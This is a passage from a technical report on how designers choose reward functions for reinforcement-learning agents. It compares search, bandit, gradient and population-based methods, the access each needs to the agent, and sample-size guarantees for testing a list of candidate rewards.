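DERL comes in two versions. The first starts every agent from the same base model and searches for one reward to use throughout training. The second trains in rounds, starting all eight agents from the best agent of the previous round, so the search can find a different reward for each stage of learning. Cheng and colleagues then trained a fresh agent with the chosen reward, or with the whole sequence in order, and tested it on tasks not used in the search, which avoids the inflation that affects a search winner's score. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over four runs, on a household simulation (ALFWorld) and a set of school science experiments (ScienceWorld).

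| Reward used in training | ALFWorld, familiar task types | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld, familiar task types | ScienceWorld, new task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
| Average of the four signals | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 |
| Best hand-designed reward | 89.1 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 |
| DERL, one reward | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| DERL, a sequence of rewards | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 |

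On familiar task types, a single learned reward was barely better than the best hand-designed one. On new types, it gained 8.7 points in ALFWorld and 3.6 in ScienceWorld.

The sequence of rewards raised success on familiar science tasks from 47.7% to 98.2%, which is some of the best evidence that a learning agent can need different rewards at different stages. But it added only about one point on new types of science task, while in ALFWorld the new types benefited. The results don't explain this difference. The two versions also searched in different ways, so changing the reward during training may not account for the whole gap between them. And the final agent in the second version follows a fixed schedule of rewards that an earlier search worked out on other agents, so its reward changes during training but doesn't respond to its own experience.

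DERL helped less on mathematics problems, where checking the answer already gives a reliable reward. After training on MATH, a set of competition problems, the agent scored 59.1% on that benchmark with the plain success reward, 54.9% with the average of four signals, and 60.5% and 60.9% with the two versions of DERL. The main benefit of the search here was avoiding the lower score that came from weighting the extra signals equally.

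Cheng and colleagues also tested whether training the proposer helps, or whether any search of the same size would work as well. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three proposers each wrote eight formulas in each of seven rounds. The final agents scored 79.2% with the trained proposer, 77.2% with GPT-4o as a fixed proposer in the style of Eureka, and 76.5% with random formulas, compared with 75.8% for the plain success reward. The average score of the agents trained during the search rose from 75.1% in the first round to 78.3% in the last under the trained proposer. Under GPT-4o it stayed between 76% and 77%. With random formulas it fluctuated, falling to 54.6% in the fourth round, and ended slightly lower than it began. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might match the trained proposer without any training.

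According to the log of one ALFWorld run, the average score of the proposer's formulas rose from 0.44 in the first round to 0.87 in the fourth, but the best score barely changed, from 0.895 to 0.898. Nearly all the improvement came from no longer writing formulas that crashed or punished success, so the proposer may mostly be learning to avoid bad formulas rather than to improve on good ones. In the fourth round it wrote the same formula three times, and the scores were 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879. The differences between good formulas are about as small as the differences between these repeats, so one training run per formula is hardly enough to tell which is better.

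DERL also relies on people to write the signals, although it tolerates mistakes in them. When Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign of the signal for correct formatting, the proposer learned to give it a negative weight, and the final agent still scored two points higher than one trained on the plain success reward. The larger limitation is that the one-reward version needed between 40 and 128 training runs before the final one, so it cannot be used for an agent that has only one lifetime to learn.

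## Choosing among a fixed list of rewards during training

A search that trains a complete agent for every candidate reward gives as much training to the worst candidate as to the best. According to Li, Tan and Wang (2026) in *Beyond Scripted Search*, such a search takes hundreds of hours for robots and similar systems. Their method uses a language model to choose candidates more carefully, but like most current methods, it still gives each one a full training run. A designer can instead list the candidates beforehand and decide during training which ones should get more experience.

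### Why a reward differs from a slot machine

The standard model for such decisions is the *multi-armed bandit*. A gambler faces a row of slot machines, each paying out at random around its own fixed average. The gambler has to try every machine to find the best one, but each pull on a poor machine costs money. Simple methods handle this well. One, ε-greedy, usually plays the machine with the best average so far, but with a small probability ε it picks a machine at random. Another, Exp3, gradually raises the probability of playing machines that have paid well, but always leaves the others some chance.

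To apply this to rewards, the designer treats each candidate as a machine and the objective reward as the payout. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, point out three ways in which rewards break the bandit's assumptions:

- **Choices affect each other.** The agent's behaviour under one reward changes the state of the environment, and so changes what the next reward can achieve.
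- **Early results are biased.** The objective reward collected just after a switch can differ systematically from what the same agent reward would bring in the long run.
- **The bias drifts.** If the agent is learning, the same reward produces different behaviour later.

A two-state example from Talvitie and Singh, in *An Experts Algorithm for Transfer Learning*, shows the first two problems. Their example compares two fixed policies, but two candidate rewards that led to these policies would pose the same difficulty. The first policy earns 0.5 per step in state 1, and returns there if it starts in state 2. The second earns 1 per step in state 2. From state 1 it earns nothing and reaches state 2 with a probability of only 0.1 per step. If a trial of the second policy starts in state 1 and lasts $n$ steps, its average payout is

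$$1 - \frac{10\,(1 - 0.9^n)}{n}.$$

The second policy's average reward per step is 0 for a trial of one step, 0.35 for ten steps and 0.90 for a hundred. In trials of 16 steps or fewer, the first policy looks better on average, although it earns half as much in the long run. Switching between the policies makes this problem worse, because each trial of the first policy returns the agent to state 1, and the second policy then has to start over.

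### AtEase: longer and longer trials

The obvious remedy is to keep each candidate in place long enough for its average to settle. The designer doesn't know how long that takes, however, and it can differ between candidates. In 2007 Talvitie and Singh proposed AtEase, which deals with this by lengthening the trials as it goes. Applied to rewards, it works as follows:

1. Run the agent under every candidate reward for $n$ steps, including candidates that did badly before, and record the objective return of each.
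2. Rank the candidates by these returns.
3. Use the best candidate for further batches of $n$ steps. If a batch earns clearly less than the candidate's trial did, drop that candidate and use the next best.
4. When one candidate has lasted for a set number of batches, or none are left, increase $n$ and return to step 1.

A candidate that starts slowly will lose the early rounds, but it gets a longer trial in every later round. AtEase never restarts the agent or the environment, so it can run within a single lifetime. Talvitie and Singh state without proof that, with high probability, it eventually does nearly as well as the best candidate.

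The repeated trials are also AtEase's main drawback. In an ordinary bandit problem with ten machines, the simpler methods overtook AtEase because it kept returning to poor machines for longer and longer stretches. In simulated robot soccer, where every episode gave an unbiased score, ε-greedy also did better on the whole. AtEase did better on a simulated delivery robot that worked without a break, where it could take a long time to judge a policy. So if the agent's policy under each reward is fixed and its work divides into short, independent episodes, a simple bandit method is probably enough.

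### Choosing among 125 rewards

Bratman and colleagues used AtEase and several other methods to choose rewards for a planning agent in a variant of the worm maze described earlier. One item of food, which earns an objective reward of 1, moves between the corridors as the worm did. The end of every corridor also has an endless supply of poorer food, which earns 0.01 per bite. The agent looks five steps ahead.

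Each candidate adds three terms to the objective reward. The first depends on how long ago the agent last visited its current location, the second on how rarely it has taken an action in a given place, and the third on its distance from the better food. Each term has a weight of −1, −0.1, 0, 0.1 or 1, so there are $5^3 = 125$ candidates, including the unchanged objective reward.

Over 20,000 steps, the agents that selected their rewards all collected more objective reward than the conventional agent, which planned with the objective reward throughout. The selection methods included AtEase, ε-greedy and Exp3. PGRD, which could set the same three weights to any value, also beat the conventional agent. An agent that had the best reward from the start outperformed them all.

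This is a good result for a list of 125, since an even split would have given each candidate only 160 steps. But it is weaker evidence for AtEase in particular, because ε-greedy and Exp3 also beat the conventional agent despite the broken assumptions. Bratman and colleagues had also switched off the check in step 3, so their AtEase kept using the winner of the trials even if it then did badly. A likely reason they all did well is that the conventional agent was easy to beat. It can see the poor food in front of it but often can't see the better food in another corridor, so it has little reason to leave, and many rewards that keep it moving would help.

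### When the best reward depends on the state

The methods so far look for one reward to use everywhere. In Bratman and colleagues' taxi experiment, the list contains no such reward. A taxi on a simulated 5-by-5 grid has to collect a passenger from one of four stops and deliver them to another of the four, chosen at random. The objective reward is 1 for a correct delivery, −0.5 for dropping the passenger in the wrong place and −0.05 for every other step.

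The list has 36 candidates:

| Candidate rewards | Number |
|---|---|
| The taxi is in a particular square | 25 |
| The passenger is at a particular stop or in the taxi | 5 |
| Time since the agent last visited its location, with five different weights | 5 |
| The objective reward | 1 |

Most of these rewards describe a single stage of the journey. A reward for having the passenger in the taxi is useful before the pickup, but afterwards it gives the agent a reason never to let the passenger out. AtEase performed poorly here because it searched for one reward to use in every state, and Bratman and colleagues found that no reward in the list was particularly useful when used that way.

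They then used Q-learning to choose the reward, treating each of the 36 rewards as an action. The Q-table estimated how much objective return would follow from giving each reward to the planner in each state. The planner then only had to reach a nearby subgoal, which takes much less planning than a whole journey. When the planner had a correct model and little time per decision, this method did much better than planning with the objective reward.

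Choosing rewards by state with Q-learning stopped working well when the planner had to learn its model. Bratman and colleagues suggest that changes in the planner may have left the Q-learner with outdated estimates. A reward that was useless in a given state while the model was poor could become useful later, but the table still held the old estimate. This is the drift problem again, and choosing by state makes it harder to handle because the method has to keep an estimate up to date for every pair of state and reward.

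All these experiments used simulated worlds, but the methods used each world as a single run, without restarting or copying it. A designer could therefore use the same methods on a real machine, if it were acceptable for the machine to behave badly during the trials.

### ORSO: a separate policy for each reward

A designer with a simulator can remove one of the three problems completely. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *ORSO*, give each candidate reward its own policy, so training under one reward no longer disturbs the others. Their method has five steps:

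1. GPT-4 writes a list of reward functions. The method tries each one briefly with a random policy and replaces any that crash or return infinite or undefined values.
2. Each remaining reward gets a new policy.
3. A selection rule picks one reward. Its policy resumes training from where it last stopped, for one hundredth of a normal training run.
4. The method scores that policy with the objective reward, updates its estimates and returns to step 3.
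5. When one policy has received a full training run, or every candidate lags too far behind an earlier best, GPT-4 writes a new list. Half of the new rewards are revisions of the best one so far and half are written from scratch. All policies start again.

The method returns the best policy found at any point, together with its reward. "Online" in its full name, Online Reward Selection and Policy Optimization, means that it selects rewards during training. All training takes place in Isaac Gym, a robot simulator. On a real robot, the policies would have to take turns on the same machine, including those that turn out to be useless.

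#### How it divides the training time

Separate policies don't solve the other two problems, because a policy's early scores may not predict its later ones. The selection rule therefore has to avoid giving up on a reward too soon. Zhang and colleagues compared five rules and got the best average results from one called D3RB. For each candidate $i$, it keeps the number of turns so far, $n_i$, the average score over those turns, $\bar u_i$, and a coefficient $d_i$ that measures how far the candidate seems to lag behind. The next turn goes to the candidate with the smallest value of

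$$d_i\sqrt{n_i}.$$

All coefficients start out equal, so at first the candidates take turns. After each turn, the rule checks whether

$$\bar u_i + \frac{d_i}{\sqrt{n_i}} + w_i < \max_j\,(\bar u_j - w_j),$$

where $w_i$ is an allowance for chance that shrinks as the number of turns grows. If this holds, candidate $i$ is behind by more than its coefficient and chance can explain, and the rule doubles $d_i$.

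Doubling a candidate's coefficient cuts its share of the training to a quarter of what a candidate with the original coefficient gets, because $2\sqrt{n_i}$ equals $\sqrt{n_j}$ when $n_i = n_j/4$. A second doubling cuts it to a sixteenth. The share never reaches zero, so a candidate that starts slowly can still improve. But the coefficient never falls, and $\bar u_i$ includes every score since the first turn, so a reward that works well only later has to make up for its low early scores.

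#### Results against Eureka under equal budgets

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to turning an object in a robot hand. They used lists of 4, 8 and 16 candidate rewards and budgets equal to 5, 10 and 15 full training runs. They mainly compared ORSO with the selection method used in Eureka, which fully trains a policy with each candidate, and gave both methods the same total amount of training.

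ORSO performed 56% better on average than methods like Eureka, according to the paper's introduction. The results section shows that this figure is the difference in objective reward at the largest budget, averaged over the six tasks but not over budgets. ORSO was also ahead at the smaller budgets, and at budgets of 10 and above its average exceeded that of expert-written rewards.

Some of the gain may come from something other than how ORSO divides training time. ORSO removes broken rewards before training, but the Eureka runs didn't, and some of their lists contained many rewards that couldn't run. The two methods also generate new candidates differently. The comparison between selection rules is cleaner because all five ran inside ORSO. Even ε-greedy, and a rule that tries every candidate a few times and then commits to the best, did substantially better than the Eureka-style baseline.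 D3RB did better still, and Exp3 came close to D3RB.

The eightfold saving is a best case for the number of graphics processors (GPUs) needed. With one GPU, ORSO matched the performance of the experts' rewards in about the same time as the baseline took with up to eight. Zhang and colleagues estimated these times from the length of a single training iteration. In their conclusion, they make the more modest claim that ORSO cuts time and computation by more than half.

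They also tested longer lists of 48 and 96 candidates on Ant, the four-legged running task, without rewriting. With 96 candidates, a budget of 15 full runs allows less than a sixth of a run for each. D3RB consistently found an effective reward. The greedier rules depended more on luck and on average didn't beat the expert's reward, while Exp3 and an even split used too much of the budget on poor candidates.

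To check the choices, Zhang and colleagues trained policies to completion with all 96 rewards. The best reward averaged 10.24, and 15 scored below 1. But 16, or one in six, scored above 9 and came within about 11% of the best. The test shows that D3RB can find one of many good rewards in a long list, which is easier than finding the only good one. For normal use, Zhang and colleagues recommend a list of eight rewards and as much training as possible.

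### Trying rewards from the same starting point

ORSO's policies diverge as they train, so it can't show which reward would be best for a policy that has already learned something. *LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) addresses this by testing rewards on copies of the same partly trained policy. At fixed points in training, language models diagnose problems and propose several changes to the agent reward. The method briefly trains one copy of the current policy with each proposed change, while another copy continues with the old reward as a control.

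If a proposal beats the control and the gain looks stable, its copy becomes the main policy and keeps the new reward. Otherwise training continues with the old reward. In a simulated game where two or three agents cooperate to collect food, Wu and colleagues report better performance and faster learning than with a fixed extra reward.

Without the control, a useless change could seem to work, because a learning agent usually improves with more training. However, the short branches favour rewards that help quickly, and the method needs a simulator to run several futures from the same moment.

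### Population-based training

Jaderberg and colleagues set the rewards of their Capture the Flag agents through *population-based training*, in which altered copies of stronger agents replace weaker ones. The agents played in teams of two in a version of the video game Quake III Arena, on maps that changed from game to game. The team that captured more flags in five minutes won.

Agents trained on wins and losses alone learned nothing. Each of the 30 agents therefore had a table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up the opponents' flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other team capture a flag. The designers fixed the sign of each reward and set its starting size at random. Training then repeated the following cycle:

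1. The agents play against others of similar skill, and each learns from its own rewards.
2. The method periodically compares an agent with another one picked at random, and uses their match records to estimate which would win.
3. If one is clearly weaker, it copies the other's policy, rewards and learning settings.
4. The method raises or lowers some of the copied rewards and settings by 20%, each with a probability of 5%.
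5. The agent then plays 1,000 games before it can change again.

Jaderberg and colleagues write that an agent copies another if its chance of beating that agent is below 70%, which would make some agents copy weaker ones. They presumably meant that the weaker agent copies the stronger when the stronger would win at least 70% of the time.

The 1,000 games in step 5, like the longer trials in AtEase, give a new reward time to affect behaviour before the method evaluates it. Unlike ORSO, population-based training doesn't keep a separate policy for each reward. A reward spreads only with the policy that was using it, so a good reward can disappear because its agent was weak for other reasons. A successful reward may also have spread because the policy it came with was strong.

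Early in the run, agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for losing a flag both doubled. Agents defended their base more towards the end, which is consistent with the larger penalty.

The clearest evidence that these changes helped comes from comparing two sets of agents with the same design and population-based training. One set used the game's standard points as a fixed reward, and the other could change its rewards. In a version of the game without opponents, which neither set had trained on, pairs with the fixed reward captured 14 flags per match and pairs with evolving rewards captured 23. This version tests navigation and teamwork more than winning, but the comparison isolates the effect of the reward better than the main comparison with human players, in which the agents also had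 a more advanced memory.

The method changes a reward by 20% at a time, which never changes its sign, so it can explore only rewards with the signs the designers chose. It could not have found the best Fish-or-Bait rewards if it had started by rewarding both foods. Jaderberg and colleagues also describe the method as greedy, and they found it difficult to keep the population diverse. If a reward makes its agent worse for longer than the 1,000-game waiting period, a stronger agent is likely to replace the agent and its reward before the reward starts to help.

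All of this depended on a simulator, because each agent trained for about 450,000 games, which would take more than four years of uninterrupted play at normal speed.

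## What each approach must know about the agent

Jaderberg and colleagues could copy and restart their Capture the Flag agents at will, because they had built the agents and ran them in a simulator. A designer with a bought-in controller, or with one robot already at work, can do much less. The methods described so far need very different kinds of access to the agent. From the least intrusive to the most, the designer may have to:

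1. run the agent under a chosen reward and read its score on the objective;
2. reset the agent, or copy it partway through training;
3. read its internal state, such as its learned model or its current policy;
4. differentiate its planner, which means calculating how a small change in the reward would change its choices;
5. differentiate its learning rule, which means calculating how a small change in the reward would change what it learns.

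A designer can have one of the later kinds of access without the earlier ones. For example, someone who wrote a robot's planner can differentiate it, but can't return the robot and its surroundings to an earlier state.

| Method | Access to the agent | Simulator | Live measure of the objective | Model of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtEase and simple bandit rules | Run and score | No | Yes | No |
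| Grid search, genetic programming, CMA-ES, Eureka | Reset | Yes | No | No |
| ORSO, population-based training, LLM-ALSO | Reset and copy | Yes | No | No |
| Search over rewards that penalise model errors | Reset, read internal state | Yes | No | Yes, the agent's own |
| PGRD | Differentiate the planner | No | Yes | Yes, the agent's own |
| LIRPG, BARFI | Differentiate the learning rule | No | Yes | No |
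| Dabney and Barto's method, Zheng and colleagues' lifetime method | Reset, differentiate the learning rule | Yes | No | No |

"No" under "Simulator" means the method can work within a single real run, although nearly all published experiments used simulated worlds. "No" under "Live measure" means the designer needs to score the objective only inside the simulator. The last column covers only what the method itself uses, because a planning agent has a model however the designer tunes its reward.

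Eureka's reports contain more than a score, but they don't require inspecting the agent's internals, because the reward code computes the value of each reward component. Devidze describes a method that does inspect the agent and designs rewards to suit its current policy, which the other techniques in the comparison ignore.

### What access buys and what it demands

A search that observes the agent only from outside gets one number from each simulated lifetime, while PGRD gets a direction for improving the reward function from every step that earns objective reward. In the small foraging world, that direction covered a table of 324 rewards. Estimating it from scores alone, by slightly changing one entry at a time, would take 325 lifetimes even if the scores had no noise. Sorg criticises exhaustive search and genetic programming for ignoring both what happens within a lifetime and what the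 designer knows about how the agent works. However, PGRD's direction is noisy and leads only to a nearby optimum, whereas a search can try a completely different reward.

To get this direction, the designer may have to change the agent, because PGRD needs a reward that varies smoothly with its parameters and an agent that picks actions by the softmax formula instead of always taking the best one. In their 2011 experiments with sampling planners, Sorg and colleagues set the softmax parameter $\tau$ to 100. At that setting, the agent favours the better of two actions by 2.7 to 1 when their planned values differ by 0.01, and by 148 to 1 when they differ by 0.05, so it is nearly greedy except in close calls.

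Most of the gradient comes from decisions between actions of nearly equal value. With two actions, the probability $\mu$ of choosing the first changes with the difference in their values at a rate of $\tau\mu(1-\mu)$. This rate is 25 when the values are equal and about 0.66 when they differ by 0.05. A larger $\tau$ makes the agent choose the worse action less often, but it also shrinks the gradient when one action is clearly better. On a machine where one bad action could cause an accident, the designer may not be able to accept any randomness in the agent's choices.

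A learning agent's update rule can also be hard to differentiate. Dabney and Barto replaced the maximum in Q-learning with an average so that they could differentiate the rule. LIRPG needs the code for the agent's update, which rules out most agents that a designer buys or rents.

### Black-box search still depends on the agent

A search that uses only scores requires no knowledge of the agent, but every score depends on the agent. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured this dependence in a version of Hungry-Thirsty with 200-step episodes. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent not hungry during training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the same rewards again.

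The rankings were barely correlated, with a Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, of between 0.04 and 0.12. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that two settings agree on which of two rewards is better only 56% of the time.

Noise in ten-run averages would also push these correlations towards zero, so the follow-up runs are better evidence. Booth and colleagues took the rewards with the largest differences and ran 1,000 more trials with them. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents with this reward averaged about 12,600 steps without hunger when the discount was 0.99, and about 94,300 when it was 0.8. This is probably because a penalty of 1 at every step adds up to −100 in the long run at a discount of 0.99 but only −5 at 0.8, so the agent's estimates must move much further before they settle. Another reward did better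 at a higher discount, with about 99,100 steps at 0.99 and about 9,900 at 0.5.

Using a reward tuned for other settings doesn't always reduce performance this much. At a discount of 0.99, the best reward for that discount averaged about 98,100 steps. The best reward for a discount of 0.5 averaged 39% fewer steps when used at 0.99, but the second-best reward for 0.5 averaged only 5% fewer.

Changing the learning algorithm had similar effects. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms with 107 rewards that people had written, and the correlations between the algorithms' rankings of those rewards ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward, agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger under DDQN, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, but only 107 steps under A2C. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still large but had shrunk by nearly half, as expected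 after picking the most extreme of many noisy comparisons. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the objective reward.

#### How experts choose rewards

People who adjust a reward by hand are also searching, usually with one agent. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 22 had used trial and error for their most recent reward. The researchers then watched 30 people work on Hungry-Thirsty for an hour. All had training or research experience in reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. Each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could earn a bonus for a top-ten agent. They tried about four rewards each. All but one changed the reward to something other than the task's objective, although every available algorithm could learn from the objective itself.

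Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, Booth and colleagues report that 15 (68%) overfitted, meaning that their rewards suited a particular learning setup at the expense of others. They counted anyone who had discarded a reward that did clearly better than the submitted one under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant submitted a reward that averaged 1,031 steps under DDQN after discarding one that averaged 138,092. The submitted rewards therefore often transferred poorly, but participants may still have chosen well for the agent they were using.

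The study also found that only 14 of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose optimal policy performed the task when food and water were in opposite corners. Most participants had ranked the four conditions by how good each seemed, without considering how rewards accumulate over time. One gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so an optimal agent would stay at the water and drink forever.

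In Fish-or-Bait, a reward with the wrong optimal policy was still the best one for a limited agent, but it came from a search that tested it on that agent. The participants' faulty rewards came from misunderstanding the return, and a more capable agent would learn the wrong behaviour from them more reliably. Booth and colleagues advise defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. In this report's terms, these are the objective reward and the agent reward.

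#### Searching for the reward and the settings together

If the best reward depends on the agent's learning settings, a designer can search for both at once. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) first examined how the two interact on a simulated lunar lander. The best weight for distance from the landing pad changed a lot with the learning settings, while the best weight for tilting hardly changed. The paper then compared three searches with equal budgets on harder tasks. The table shows median scores on two tasks, making a human-like robot travel far and making a robot arm wipe a table. The agents were trained with SAC, a standard learning algorithm for continuous control.

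| What the search could change | Human-like robot | Table wiping |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default values) | 3,273 | 101 |
| Reward only | 5,284 | 108 |
| Learning settings only | 4,881 | 132 |
| Both | 6,033 | 136 |

Tuning the reward helped more than tuning the settings on the robot, but less on the table. A designer usually won't know which will help more on a new task, which is a good reason to search both. On two easier tasks, searching both together generally did no better than the best single search, but it didn't take noticeably longer.

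The best reward can also depend on the learner in language model training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports training several language models with the same set of reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. The reward model that produced the most real improvement differed between language models.

Some rewards carry over between agents. In *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025), reward networks trained with one algorithm also sped up learning or improved the final result for others, including when transferred from Q-learning to SARSA. In 2010, Sorg and colleagues tested a Q-learning agent on Acrobot, dividing each joint angle and speed into bins. Roughly the same reward, the height of the tip minus 0.1, was best for every number of bins they tried. A designer can hope that a reward will transfer,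 but has to test it on the new agent. Metoyer searched with only one configuration of PPO and lists this as a limitation.

### Matching reward features to the agent's limits

Online tuning and offline search can only combine the features that the designer supplies. A designer who knows how the agent fails can supply features that address the failure, such as the patrol bonus that made up for the agent's short planning horizon in the worm maze.

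In the Dark Room experiment, from the same 2010 paper as the worm maze, the agent's model is wrong in one place. Worms appear alternately in two corners on the right side of a small grid, and a dark room covers two squares in the middle. The agent sees the worm and its own location, but cannot tell the two dark squares apart. It plans without a depth limit, using a model that treats the dark squares as a single square. With the objective reward, it keeps entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side.

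Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for visiting places that the agent models badly. The difficulty is to tell a bad model from ordinary chance, since one move in ten fails at random. For each possible outcome of an action, the agent keeps a running average $m$ of its prediction errors:

$$m \leftarrow m + 0.1\,(\delta - m),$$

where $\delta$ is $1-p$ if the predicted outcome happens and $-p$ if it doesn't, and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it. Suppose the model correctly gives a move a 0.9 chance of success. The error is then 0.1 nine times in ten and −0.9 once in ten, which averages to zero. In the dark room, the agent makes the same error repeatedly, so the errors don't cancel. The penalty uses the square of $m$, averaged over the parts of the model.

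This penalty alone would be harmful at the start, when the model is inaccurate everywhere. The reward therefore includes a small bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, and this bonus fades with experience. A search in simulation set the weights at 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for rarely tried actions.

Sorg and colleagues then tried the same agent and features in a windy world, where a fan blows the agent away from the worm and breaks a different assumption in its model. These are the average numbers of worms per step over 200,000 steps:

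| Agent reward | Dark Room | Windy world |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Weights tuned in the Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Weights tuned in the windy world | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights (0.25, −1, 0.05) | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the badly modelled places | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The tuned rewards make the agent take a longer route but don't correct its model, and an agent that could find its way through the dark room would do better still. But the weights transferred almost perfectly between the two worlds, and even rough values worked. Booth and colleagues changed the learner while keeping the task fixed, whereas here the world changed and the agent kept its limitation. Two small worlds are limited evidence, but the results suggest that a reward designed around an agent's weakness can transfer better to a new world than to a new agent.

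These features require different kinds of access to the agent. Any program that watches the agent's observations and actions can compute a recency bonus. The model-error penalty requires the agent's own predictions, even if a black-box search sets its weight. Sorg's dissertation also describes a bonus for uncertainty in the agent's beliefs about its world, meant for an agent that tracks this uncertainty but lacks the resources to plan how to reduce it. In a hunt for a hidden monster, this bonus worked with a wide range of weights. A bonus based only on how often the agent had tried an action did very badly at large weights, because the agent spent most of its time on safe, uninformative actions such as turning in circles.

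Knowing how the agent chooses actions can also shrink the search. In the foraging and Dark Room experiments, Sorg and colleagues considered only weights whose squares add up to 1, because doubling every reward doesn't change what a greedy planner does. This shortcut would be wrong for PGRD, because its agent is a softmax agent, and doubling the reward has the same effect on it as doubling $\tau$.

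### Othello: tuning for the planner or ignoring it

Game programs commonly use leaf values, the end-of-path estimates mentioned earlier. The designer can learn leaf values without considering the planner, or tune them to suit it. Sorg compared leaf values with tuned rewards in Othello, using a UCT planner that simulated 100 paths per move. The objective reward was 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. The opponent was a fixed UCT player that planned to the same depth and used the objective reward.

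Each method adjusted 64 weights, one for each square of the board. A reward applied the weights to every position along a path, while a leaf value applied them only to the last position. PGRD tuned both the rewards and one set of leaf values based on how they affected this planner's results. SARSA learned a second set of leaf values by estimating how good positions were, without considering how the planner would use the estimates. A SARSA agent without a planner learned a third set by playing a million games against itself.

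At a planning depth of 2, rewards did no better than leaf values. At depth 16, about a quarter of a game, PGRD's reward kept improving and beat every set of leaf values. SARSA's leaf values improved at first and then got worse with further training. Sorg argues that SARSA was moving towards the true values of positions, which weren't the most useful ones for this planner, and had passed through a good set by chance.

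The Othello results don't establish this explanation, because the leaf values from self-play were also produced without regard to the planner, yet they beat SARSA's at depth 16. The mazes with pits provide clearer evidence, because Sorg and colleagues could calculate the exact value of every state. At depth 5, leaf values that PGRD had tuned for UCT did better than the exact values, so exact leaf values aren't necessarily the best way to compensate for sampling errors earlier in the path.

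At depth 32, PGRD's reward again finished ahead in Othello, but only because SARSA's leaf values had deteriorated after about 15,000 games. The best reward and the best leaf values found at any time didn't differ significantly, so a designer who had saved the best SARSA version would have done about as well at this depth while ignoring the planner. Sorg suggests that 100 paths were too few for such a depth, leaving errors that neither method could correct.

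### Which methods are available for a given agent

A designer can work through these questions before comparing costs:

1. **Can the designer replace the agent's reward?** If not, none of these methods applies.
2. **Can the designer measure the objective while the agent works?** If not, the search has to happen beforehand, in a simulator that can score the objective.
3. **Is there a simulator in which the designer can restart the agent?** If so, grid search, genetic programming and language-model search are available for any agent. If not, the choice is between bandit methods such as AtEase and the gradient methods that work within one run.
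4. **Can the designer save and copy a partly trained agent?** ORSO, population-based training and LLM-ALSO need this.
5. **Does the agent plan, and can the designer edit the planner?** PGRD needs the planner's gradient and an agent that can safely choose some actions at random.
6. **Does the agent learn by an update that the designer can differentiate?** If so, LIRPG is available. BARFI also needs training to settle after each change of reward.
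7. **Can the reward read the agent's predictions or uncertainty?** If not, the designer can still use features of the agent's history, such as recency.
8. **Will the agent's algorithm, settings or planning depth change later?** If so, the designer should search over those settings together with the reward, or keep several good rewards and test them again after the change.

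## What can be proved about each approach

For many agents, these questions will leave more than one method to choose from. A designer can then compare their guarantees: whether each method finds the best reward or only a good one nearby, how much experience it needs, and whether the guarantee covers a real run or only a simulator. Several methods worked in experiments that didn't meet the conditions of their theorems, so a missing guarantee is not a reason to expect failure.

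### Testing a fixed list

Offline search over a fixed list has the simplest guarantee, and it requires no theory of how the agent works. Suppose the list has $K$ candidate rewards, and the designer scales the objective return so that every lifetime scores between 0 and 1. Write $U(R)$ for the expected score of candidate $R$ and $\hat U(R)$ for its average over $N$ independent simulated lifetimes, each with a fresh agent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random numbers, limits the chance of a large error:

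$$P\big(|\hat U(R) - U(R)| > t\big) \le 2e^{-2Nt^2}.$$

Set $t = \epsilon/2$. The chance that at least one of the $K$ averages is off by more than $\epsilon/2$ is no greater than the sum of the individual chances, $2Ke^{-N\epsilon^2/2}$. This sum is at most $\delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every average is then within $\epsilon/2$ of the truth. In that case the winner $\hat R$, which has the highest measured average, is nearly as good as the best candidate $R^*$:

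$$U(\hat R) \ge \hat U(\hat R) - \frac{\epsilon}{2} \ge \hat U(R^*) - \frac{\epsilon}{2} \ge U(R^*) - \epsilon.$$

The winner's measured score is also within $\epsilon/2$ of its true score, so this many lifetimes would keep the winner's curse small.

The grid for Hungry-Thirsty had 3,240 rewards. With $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $800 \ln 129{,}600$, or about 9,400 lifetimes for each reward. That is roughly 30 million lifetimes for the whole grid, or 2.3 trillion steps at 75,000 steps per lifetime. An $\epsilon$ of 0.05 corresponds to 3,750 steps without hunger. Doubling the number of rewards adds only about 555 lifetimes per reward, but halving $\epsilon$ quadruples the lifetimes needed for each one.

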